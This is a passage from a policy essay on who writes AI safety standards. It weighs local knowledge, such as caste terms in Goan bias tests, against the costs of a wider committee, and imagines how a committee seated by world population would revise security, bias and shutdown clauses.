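Origin is also a crude substitute for local knowledge. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes in the Indian state of Goa, notes that Konkani speakers use their own caste terms. *Bamon* means Brahmin, and *Chardo* is a caste found only in Goa. The models it tested had probably learned mainly from the terms used in the rest of India. A member from Delhi would add something to a committee in Brussels, but might not know the Goan terms either.

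Still, expertise and origin can be combined. A good Yoruba test requires knowledge of Yoruba and of how models fail, but these can come from different people. *LSR* and *Inspect India Evals* both run their tests with free software from the British AI Security Institute. This division of labour seems sensible, because the software saved each team from building its own, and the teams supplied knowledge of languages and local risks that its makers lacked.

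### The costs of a wider committee

A seat on a standards committee may bring no influence. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months to get access to the European committee's documents. An engineer from Accra who faced the same delay might see the draft only after others had settled the main questions. Civil society experts on the committee did say that they were making a positive difference in working groups, but they did not name a clause they had influenced.

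More members can also slow the work, and delay does harm. While European standards were late, people refused a loan by a credit-scoring system went without protections that the AI Act had promised them. But a small, wealthy committee can stall without new members too. The dispute that held up the European quality management standard for over a year mainly involved experienced experts and companies from rich countries.

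States may use wider membership to pursue their own interests. A government might send an official to keep politically awkward risks out of a text, or to add a complaint about a rival, like the one about export controls in China's framework. The White House order to NIST shows that established participants pose this danger too. But governments can also raise uncomfortable subjects. The Indian ministry's tests, for example, cover caste and incitement to violence between religious communities.

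These risks are a reason to choose members for their expertise and to publish their comments, so that others can see whose interests a proposal serves. They are a weaker reason to keep the present membership, because the current members also have interests.

### A committee drawn by population

If the seats on a 100-person committee matched the world's population, India and China would have about 35 between them, Africa 18, and Europe, the United States and Canada 14. The other 33 would go to the rest of Asia, Latin America and Oceania. What would this committee write differently if its new members were as skilled as the old ones, had time to take part and could work in their own languages?

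| Document | Clauses that would probably stay | Clauses that would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Security control list | Limits on access, logging, human approval for risky actions | Tests in every language a product accepts; examples involving national identity and mobile payment systems |
| Bias test | Most questions on age, gender and disability | New questions on caste, region and language; questions on race only where they fit |
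| Catastrophic-risk annex | Tests of human oversight and shutdown | Measures of severity; rules on who can shut a system down and what happens to those who depend on it |

The security list would change least, because its core controls follow from how software works and a committee in Lagos would have no reason to drop them. That committee might turn language testing from a footnote into a requirement, which would cost a company selling in 40 languages much more than one selling in two. Members from countries where most people pay by phone might also give more space to fraud through payment systems.

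The bias test would change most if members were drawn by population. India's members would surely add caste, but a global test cannot include every local prejudice, and members from Brazil would have little use for questions about *Bamon* and *Chardo*. The committee would probably do better to agree on a shared method and a core of common questions, then let each country write the rest. BharatBBQ largely worked this way. The Pacific islands, with well under one percent of the world's people, would probably get no seat, so allocating seats by population would still exclude some of the people missing from the present lists.

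The drafters' profession might matter more than their nationality for the catastrophic-risk annex. The Cloud Security Alliance describes them as professionals in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security. Their counterparts in Delhi or Brasília would probably worry about many of the same things, and a test of whether a system obeys a shutdown command would be the same anywhere.

Drafters from different regions might disagree about the details of shutdown, though. Suppose a hospital in Kampala relies on a model that runs in an American data centre. A kill switch protects its patients if the model gets out of control, but it also lets a foreign company turn off a service that doctors need that night. Drafters from countries that import most of their AI would have good reason to ask for a warning where possible, a backup that works without the model, and a say in when the model is restarted.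 They might also measure damage against the size of a country's economy instead of in dollars.
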